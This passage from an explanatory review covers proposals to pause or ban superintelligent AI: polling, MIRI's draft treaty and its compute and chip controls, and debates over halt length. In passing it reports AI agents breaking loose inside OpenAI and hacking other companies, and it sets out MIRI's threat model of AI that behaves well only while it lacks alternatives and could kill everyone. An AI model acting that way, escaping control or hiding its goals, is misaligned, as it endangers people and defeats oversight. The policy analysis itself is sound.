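The same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released that month, asked respondents to choose among four speeds for AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

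Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Yet 82 per cent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Some voters evidently think strict standards can meet that demand without a ban.

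Polls also show little attachment to an exit condition. In September 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence permanently. Likely voters supported it by 68 per cent to 25. Campaigners therefore cannot cite such polls as support for the statement's particular conditions. The polls are better evidence that building superintelligence lacks strong public buy-in in the United States.

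### A loose definition

Critics complained that nobody could apply the statement's definition. The institute defined superintelligence in the statement as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release as AI that does so on "most" of them. A system that beat every human at 60 tasks out of 100 would be superintelligent only by the second definition. A ban on development also has to take effect before the system exists, when nobody can test it.

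Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, whom Shapira introduces in a later debate with Tegmark as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Both points are fair, because people can campaign for a law before its terms are defined, but the law itself needs definitions, and an inspector can spot a child in a factory more easily than a dangerous ability in a partly trained model.

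Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz pointed out that the loudest critics also expected superintelligence to be many years away. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect them until then. This holds only if legislators set the ban's threshold close to superintelligence. If they follow the treaty drafters who want a wide safety margin, the ban would cover ordinary frontier research.

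### A consensus that never comes

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to stop AI more or less permanently. A minority of scientists could withhold consensus indefinitely, with or without good reason. But Russell said in the press release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which for him is very low but not zero.

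Other signatories seem to want more than that. Bengio called for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through their own faults or misuse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both described superintelligence as completely unnecessary, so evidence of safety might not change their minds. Signatories who all support the ban could therefore disagree about lifting it.

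Ball's objection was almost the reverse. He said he would have stayed silent if the text had read "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball. But the condition does create a difficulty that a permanent ban avoids. If producing the safety evidence requires experiments on ever more capable systems, the ban may forbid the work needed to lift it.

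### The power to enforce it

Ball also argued that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but he feared that such coordination would create a world organisation with essentially unchecked power. It would have to watch chips, data centres and perhaps researchers in every country, and whoever controlled it could use those powers for other ends.

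Mowshowitz denied that these are the only two choices, and objected that Ball's reasoning would lead the world to build superintelligence at the first opportunity. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they let people learn that others share their concern and then work out specific plans. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. A commenter in the same exchange noted that countries already ban unsafe technologies without creating a central authority.

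That last comparison is weaker because most product bans can tolerate some cheating, whereas one defector could use this technology to endanger everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published a month later, was one attempt at a specific plan. The draft concedes that it would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argues that the present course carries more. Supporters of the statement have not committed to that treaty or any other. This helped attract a broad coalition, but it also means someone can sign in favour of the ban and later reject every means of enforcing it.

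### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups repeated the demand with small changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* keeps public buy-in as a condition, but would prohibit superintelligence "until" scientists broadly agree that it "can be done" safely, while the 2025 statement requires a consensus that it "will be done" safely. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists but expect a rushed company to ignore it, which would satisfy the declaration but not the statement. "Until" also implies that the ban ends once the conditions hold, whereas the 2025 statement's "not lifted before" leaves that open.

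The drafters may not have intended either difference, and the signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the declaration's principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports the coalition's own poll, in which 69 per cent agreed with a prohibition on these terms and 9 per cent disagreed. The declaration also demands off-switches for powerful AI systems, a requirement that could apply long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

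## MIRI's case for an indefinite halt and its draft agreement, 2025

A month after the Statement on Superintelligence, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has no end date and would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops large training runs, registers AI chips and bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

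### Why MIRI thinks tests cannot settle the matter

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite moratorium in 2023, and he and Nate Soares made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A shorter version appears in Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025), *The Problem*. Together with the commentary on the draft treaty, it gives an argument with five premises:

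1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. A superintelligence would very probably pursue goals.
3. Present methods do not let developers choose those goals, so it would very probably have the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect.
5. Nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

MIRI concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding.

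Computers have sometimes overtaken people very quickly. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating a professional in a match to never losing to the best professionals. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence about messier abilities such as running a company.

MIRI's case depends most on its claim about goals. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more inside a model, and nobody can edit those numbers to give it a chosen aim. MIRI's drafters point out that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model into forbidden answers. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents, from which the world recovered,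 show that training does not reliably produce obedience, but they do not show that a more capable system would have a goal that required killing people.

MIRI would not be reassured if today's models behaved perfectly. The drafters expect the hardest problems to appear only when systems are too powerful for people to recover from a mistake. Good behaviour reveals little while a model has no alternative, as with the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues would ban. On this view, a laboratory could pass every test on existing systems and still lack the evidence it needs about the first dangerous system.

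That is a good reason to doubt that tests could ever prove safety, but tests might still be informative. If AI changes gradually, each generation may reveal some of the faults of the next, and developers could stop when the signs got worse. Scher, one of the draft's four authors, answers that AI development is like driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but cannot see where it is. The drafters add that stopping late would be harder to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

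Some companies hope that AI will solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. The drafters call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". An AI capable enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and a weaker one might not be able to solve it.

The drafters think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, so the case for the treaty does not depend on the book's near-certainty. A 10 per cent risk is too high, by the break-even formula, for anyone who considers extinction more than nine times as bad as success would be good. The drafters also cite an earlier MIRI paper by Peter Barnett and Scher to argue that a halt would reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment and misuse. A government could therefore support the treaty without accepting MIRI's view of the goals AI would have.

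### A coalition led by two countries

The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The drafters therefore want a worldwide agreement, but would put those two countries, the leading AI powers, in charge.

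An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. It would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries one reason to join.

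The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the practical rules use training compute instead:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved techniques and need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
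| Above 10^24 FLOP | Members prohibit the run, unless the technical body exempts it |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Members prohibit the run, unless the technical body exempts it |

The 2023 compute-cap treaty had the same upper limit as MIRI's draft, but it would also have banned possessing and using models above that limit. MIRI's draft would let people keep using them. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and developers had published the weights of many, so governments could not realistically recall them. Governments could still stop anyone from substantially retraining them.

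In the middle tier, the developer bears the burden of proof, since either inspector can withhold approval. The inspectors must check the code against a list of approved techniques, but the draft sets no level of risk at which they must approve or refuse. The draft assumes that anyone training above the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

### Registering and watching the chips

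These limits can work only if governments know where the chips are. Each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Members would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

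Owners would keep their chips, though a small laboratory might have to move its chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. A large data centre could stay where it is. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward. The drafters think this tracking is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

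Inspectors then have to tell permitted uses from forbidden training. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the technical body could require slow cables that make large training runs impractical. It could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun declared work to check the declarations. Owners would have to switch off any chips the body could not verify.

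A member that suspected cheating could request an inspection of the site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the whole Council would need to approve the inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The agreement would also rely on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum, to catch what the inspectors miss.

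### Research limits and permitted uses

Better algorithms could produce stronger models with the same compute, so the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but members could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

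People could still use existing chatbots, and companies could still sell them. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling and drug discovery would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The technical body could allow training runs above the limits for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

### A permitted run and a forbidden one

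A hypothetical company wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP on 256 H100s that are already in a declared facility. It would send the technical body its training code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run uses only approved techniques and give written consent. At the speed the drafters assume, the run would take about four and a half days. The technical body could request copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also test the finished model to learn how much a run of this size can now achieve.

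A second company wants to train a general assistant with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used for its open model gpt-oss-120B. With 10,000 H100s, it could finish in six days, but its application would almost certainly fail. Although the Director-General can exempt activities considered safe, the draft has no test that a general model could pass to qualify.

If the company went ahead in its own data centre, inspectors would probably notice, because the run would need fast connections and would not match its declared work. If it used 16 unregistered chips instead, the run would take ten years. A hundred such clusters working together could in theory finish in five weeks, but the company would have to declare them, because the treaty counts chips networked for one job as a single cluster.

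### Sanctions and the use of force

A government that discovered the second run would have to stop and report it. If it refused, the Council could call for sanctions or demand that it give up chips. As a last resort, any member could take what the treaty calls "Protective Actions", whether or not the target had joined the treaty. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

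Yudkowsky's 2023 article also proposed air strikes, but the treaty attaches conditions to the use of force. A member that used force would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate against measured action. The drafters argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence. But a country with nuclear weapons might not keep that promise after an attack on its soil, and the United States or China could block any Council ruling against its own use of force.

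### Changing, leaving and ending the treaty

The Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that members must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council would hold a review conference every three years. Other countries could attend and recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

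A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, so it would lose much of its AI industry by leaving. It would also remain a possible target for force. The drafters admit that such barriers can fail, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

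The treaty is "of unlimited duration", and none of its 15 articles sets a condition for lifting the ban. The United States and China could presumably end it by amendment, and no other country would have a vote.

### What could end the halt

In the commentary, the drafters do suggest when the restrictions might end, though they leave the details open to debate. Their possible conditions are:

- a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems
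- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and the path the drafters sketch ends with safe development. They think that could take decades. They also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

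As written, none of these conditions is a testable standard. The record of solved problems could become one if a panel listed the problems in advance, as in one of the options Finke considered. But that standard would conflict with MIRI's own argument, because researchers would build their record on systems weak enough to be legal, and MIRI holds that success with weak systems cannot show that a method will work on a superintelligence. The exemption for safety evaluations might let researchers study somewhat stronger models, though the draft sets no limit on how strong. The decision would then rest mainly on expert consensus, and as with the Statement on Superintelligence, it would be unclear who counts as an expert and how many must agree.

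A defender could answer that a test written today would be bad because nobody yet knows what to measure. When readers complained online that MIRI's treaty had no exit plan, one reply was that the treaty creates a body with the power to change the rules. That body gives governments a way to decide, but a developer still could not find out what evidence would satisfy them.

### Hidden chips and unwilling governments

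The drafters accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and chip tracking, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, see MIRI's treaty as one of two longer-term regimes that could follow a slowdown of about a year.

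The drafters think inspectors could easily find a secret data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but the drafters deliberately set that limit below the level they consider dangerous. The same chips would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would give an informant or an analyst studying electricity use much longer to notice.

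A related worry is that countries outside the treaty would keep developing frontier AI. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing could deter and detect such projects. This is persuasive for most countries, but it would be much less so for China if China left the treaty, because China has the beginnings of its own supply chain.

### Policing research

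Research is harder to monitor than chips, which are bulky and expensive, because ideas can be shared by email. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview those people and keep track of where they work. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and the drafters concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

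It would also be hard to define what is forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate work that makes AI more capable from other uses of compute at AI companies. They found the boundaries too fuzzy to classify work exactly, and preferred to include some harmless work rather than miss something important. Including harmless work may be acceptable when the penalty is less compute, but under MIRI's treaty governments would have to punish people. A chemist who found a more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model might have broken the law by accident. The drafters foresee this and want a secure channel for reporting such discoveries.

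MIRI cites as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone created it, even in a private company. The American government tried in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional. The Act is therefore evidence that governments have tried to control ideas, but it leaves open whether a ban on AI research would survive in court.

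Critics also fear the power this would give to the state. The drafters reply that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a rival plan known as Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public instead of banning it. That avoids policing research, but anyone with enough hidden chips could use the published methods.

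### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A fixed limit therefore permits stronger models over time. Measured by the methods in use when the treaty begins, the 10^24 limit after t years is worth

*10^24 × 3^t FLOP*

which reaches 10^26 after a little over four years. If the research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year (an invented figure), that would take about 18 years. To keep the permitted ability constant at the faster rate, the technical body would have to lower the limit to about 10^22 within the same four years, and 16 unregistered chips can reach that in a week. Beyond that point, governments might have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

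Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could suddenly make the limit far too high.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that made this problem look more urgent in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*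 (2026). Since June, Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers.

These models could still have used up to 100 times as much compute as MIRI would allow, so the figures do not show that anyone can train a frontier model within the limit. The figures matter more for secret projects. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s, half the size that the drafters think intelligence services can probably find, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. Its operators would also need Anthropic's methods, which are mostly secret.

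In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, and was especially worried about Plan A. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic had described most, but not all, of its models, so the most capable ones might have used more. He reasoned that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a model of the same quality would still take 10^26 FLOP.

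Developers can also improve a model without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on a measure of that stage, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140. MIRI's separate limit on retraining older models is meant to restrict such gains. The limit does not cover better prompts, which could make an old model more capable without further training.

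The technical body would therefore test models below the limit to see how far methods had advanced, and the Director-General could lower the limit in an emergency. But either the United States or China could refuse to extend the cut after 30 days. The old limit would then return, and the models it allowed would get stronger each year the two countries disagreed.

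## The dispute over how long a halt should last, 2026

An open-ended treaty like MIRI's risks becoming a permanent ban, because its exit condition may be impossible to meet. In 2026, several writers who take the risk of extinction seriously pointed out that waiting has drawbacks too, and tried to work out when they outweigh the benefits. Their answers range from a few months to many years.

### What restraint buys and what it risks

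In March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that slowing AI gives safety research more time, which is valuable even if AI systems do most of that research. Some opponents of any slowdown admit that humanity might not survive without one, and Carlsmith sums up their position for such cases as "our plan is to die".

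He also thinks restraint could do harm, because democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states and an international regime might put too much power in a few hands. Inside one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. Rival states have no neutral body to do this. If Chinese staff helped review an American safety case, the United States would expect its secrets to leak. Governments could avoid the problem by stopping everything, but they would then have no way to approve anything later.

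Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last decades. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could prevent this for at least a few years. Those would also be the most useful years, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. He would rather have regulators approve each new level of capability than impose one long pause, and would let them adjust the standard if illegal projects were catching up.

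Carlsmith judges how long a delay is worthwhile by comparing the yearly fall in AI risk with the harm that safe superintelligence might have prevented that year. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1 per cent. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as it cuts AI risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He expects delay to meet this threshold easily for some years, but perhaps not for decades. He warns against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus before a halt can end, since the world would remain exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

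### A simple model of the best waiting time

A model with invented figures shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year. Each year of delay costs 0.5 per cent of the value at stake. When the risk is p, another year of waiting pays only if

*0.2 × p > 0.5%*

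so waiting stops paying when the risk reaches 2.5 per cent. The first year cuts the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, which is well worth half a point. The seventh cuts it from about 2.6 to 2.1 per cent, which barely covers the cost, and an eighth would not. The best wait is therefore about seven years. It preserves 94.4 per cent of the value at stake (100 − 2.1 − 3.5), compared with 90 per cent for going ahead at once.

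The answer changes with each figure:

| Change to the figures | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% | 7 years |
| Risk starts at 50% | 2.5% | 14 years |
| Risk starts at 5% | 2.5% | 4 years |
| Risk falls by half each year | 1% | 4 years |
| Risk falls by a tenth each year | 5% | 7 years |
| Risk falls by a twentieth each year | 10% | None |
| Delay costs 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 14 years |
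| Delay costs 1% a year | 5% | 4 years |

A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the risk at which it should end. The wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when a high starting risk is combined with slow research. If the risk started at 95 per cent and fell by a twentieth a year, waiting would be worthwhile for more than 40 years, so people as pessimistic as MIRI's researchers can reasonably ask for a halt lasting decades.

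With the original figures, a wait of 20 years, the minimum in *A Narrow Path*, would reduce the risk to about 0.1 per cent. But the delay would also reduce the value by 10 per cent, so people would be no better off than if they had never waited. If the risk started at 50 per cent, waiting 20 years would be nearly as good as waiting 14 years, the best length.

An earlier model of this kind, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), reached a similar result. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But nobody has measured any of the three figures that determine the answer, and a regulator could not tell a risk of 2.5 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

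### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known with a 2014 book. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have 1,400. Building it at once rather than never would then raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction, x, satisfies

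*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This startling figure does not mean that people should accept such a risk today, because they could also wait for it to fall. For that choice, Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where p₀ is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. With a starting risk of 10 per cent that falls by a fifth a year, the formula gives a wait of only five weeks. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, it gives about seven years.

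The five-week answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the population a year. Carlsmith thinks 2.5 per cent is too high. The lower rate is a better guide to a wait of a few years, because most people alive today will die much later than that. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.75 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about five and a half years.

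When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that he had left out the interests of future generations. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, a few years' delay to make it less likely looks like a small sacrifice. Carlsmith gives those lives a lot of weight, which is one reason he favours longer delays.

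Bostrom favours a late pause. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they deploy it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slows. The best pause in the model therefore often lasts months or a few years.

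He also models a pause in which researchers can test the system. A system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so the tests expose very dangerous systems but seldom distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is to deploy if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. This makes good use of weak evidence, but it requires researchers to contain the finished system while they study it. MIRI's drafters would stop much earlier because they doubt that anyone could contain such a system.

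The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead*, where he calls the position in Bostrom's paper "AI accelerationism" and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second.

Bostrom argues that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, since they may not live through a long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. They recommend brain preservation instead, in the hope that doctors can one day revive the patient. Carlsmith answers that even a 50 per cent chance of revival would only halve what people lose by dying during a delay, and he thinks the real chance is well below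 that.

### The fear of never restarting

A pause could also last longer than its purpose requires. Bostrom warns of a "permaban", in which a short moratorium keeps being extended. The people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By then, others like them would have taken over.

He thinks the danger of a pause becoming permanent depends on the kind of pause. If a leading company uses its lead to slow down, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Carlsmith has nearly the opposite worry, that a ban would leak or that governments would leave it. He considers permanently giving up superintelligence a serious mistake, but does not expect people to have that option. Each danger makes the other less likely,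 since a ban that leaks badly is unlikely to last forever.

On 30 November 2026, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) made the economic case against stopping in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and argues that AI advances through better chips and growing investment. Because investment depends on momentum, wolajacy expects that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding like those of the 1970s and 1980s. After that, only steady improvements in chips would advance AI.

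This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one, because chips would still improve. If their value for money doubled every two years (an assumed rate), a 100-fold improvement would take about 13 years. Even so, a seven-year halt followed by a 13-year winter would total 20 years, the delay that cancelled the whole benefit of waiting in the simple model.

The policy writer Anton Leicht fears that AI development would resume under worse conditions after a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical reply to his post "Press Play To Continue", lists his reasons for thinking things are going well now: several developers compete, democracies control the chip supply chain, and there is little "compute overhang", unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump when training resumed. According to the reply, Leicht implicitly treats a pause as a fresh draw from all the ways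 AI development could go. If the present situation is better than average, a new draw will probably be worse.

But governments could keep some conditions from changing unpredictably during a pause. For example, they could limit chip production to prevent an overhang. Leicht's worry is stronger for conditions they cannot preserve, such as the democracies' control of advanced chips, which China is working to end.

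Three weeks before wolajacy's post, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) said in *Live disagreements with people around me* that she saw little risk of a halt lasting for an extremely long time. "Forever is a long time", she wrote, and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compared the fear of permanent stagnation to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. A reader of *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* similarly expects people to want to resume once they have good reason to trust the AI systems.

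People may not revive a technology even if they remember it. Airlines stopped flying supersonic passenger jets in 2003 and have not resumed, although engineers still know how to build them. Superintelligence would offer far more than a faster flight, which favours Grace's view. But Bostrom's point about officials who always prefer to wait a little longer still applies.

The simple model shows how much this disagreement matters. Let w be the chance that a seven-year halt never ends, and suppose that a permanent halt would be as bad as a disaster. The halt is better than going ahead at once only if

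*(1 − w) × 94.4 > 90*

or w is below about 5 per cent. If people could still enjoy half the value at stake without superintelligence, the limit would be about 10 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait would be worthwhile even if it had a 40 per cent chance of never ending. Someone who thinks disaster is likely can therefore share wolajacy's fear of stagnation and still want a halt.

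### A year or two, or many years

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both wanted to slow AI down but disagreed about how much time safety required. Lifland (2026) responded for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a day after Amodei published his second essay on the subject. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small" with little more than a slowdown inside the United States. The group thinks making the risks that small would take many years. It denies that researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

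The estimates reflect different views of safety research. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Carlsmith is more hopeful about them, and thinks a few years could be very useful if AI systems can do the research safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use a halt to enhance human intelligence, so smarter people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work.

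How long a halt can last also depends on China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A slowdown in one country can last only as long as that country's lead. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far shorter than the years required, so he wants an international agreement.

Carlsmith's account of the incentives suggests that such an agreement may be easier to keep than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to race, you have reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so you would probably hold back as well. Each government's choice depends on what it expects of the other,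 so expecting a race can cause one. The example fails if one government does not believe in the danger, because it may race whatever the other does.

In that case, the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The American pause would then end because diplomacy had failed, even if nobody had learned how to make superintelligence safe.

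## Company proposals to slow development without stopping, 2026

The AI Futures Project's pause would need an order from the American government. Anthropic had once promised to pause voluntarily if its safeguards fell behind its models. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured pacing instead, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

### Anthropic's 2023 promise and its replacement

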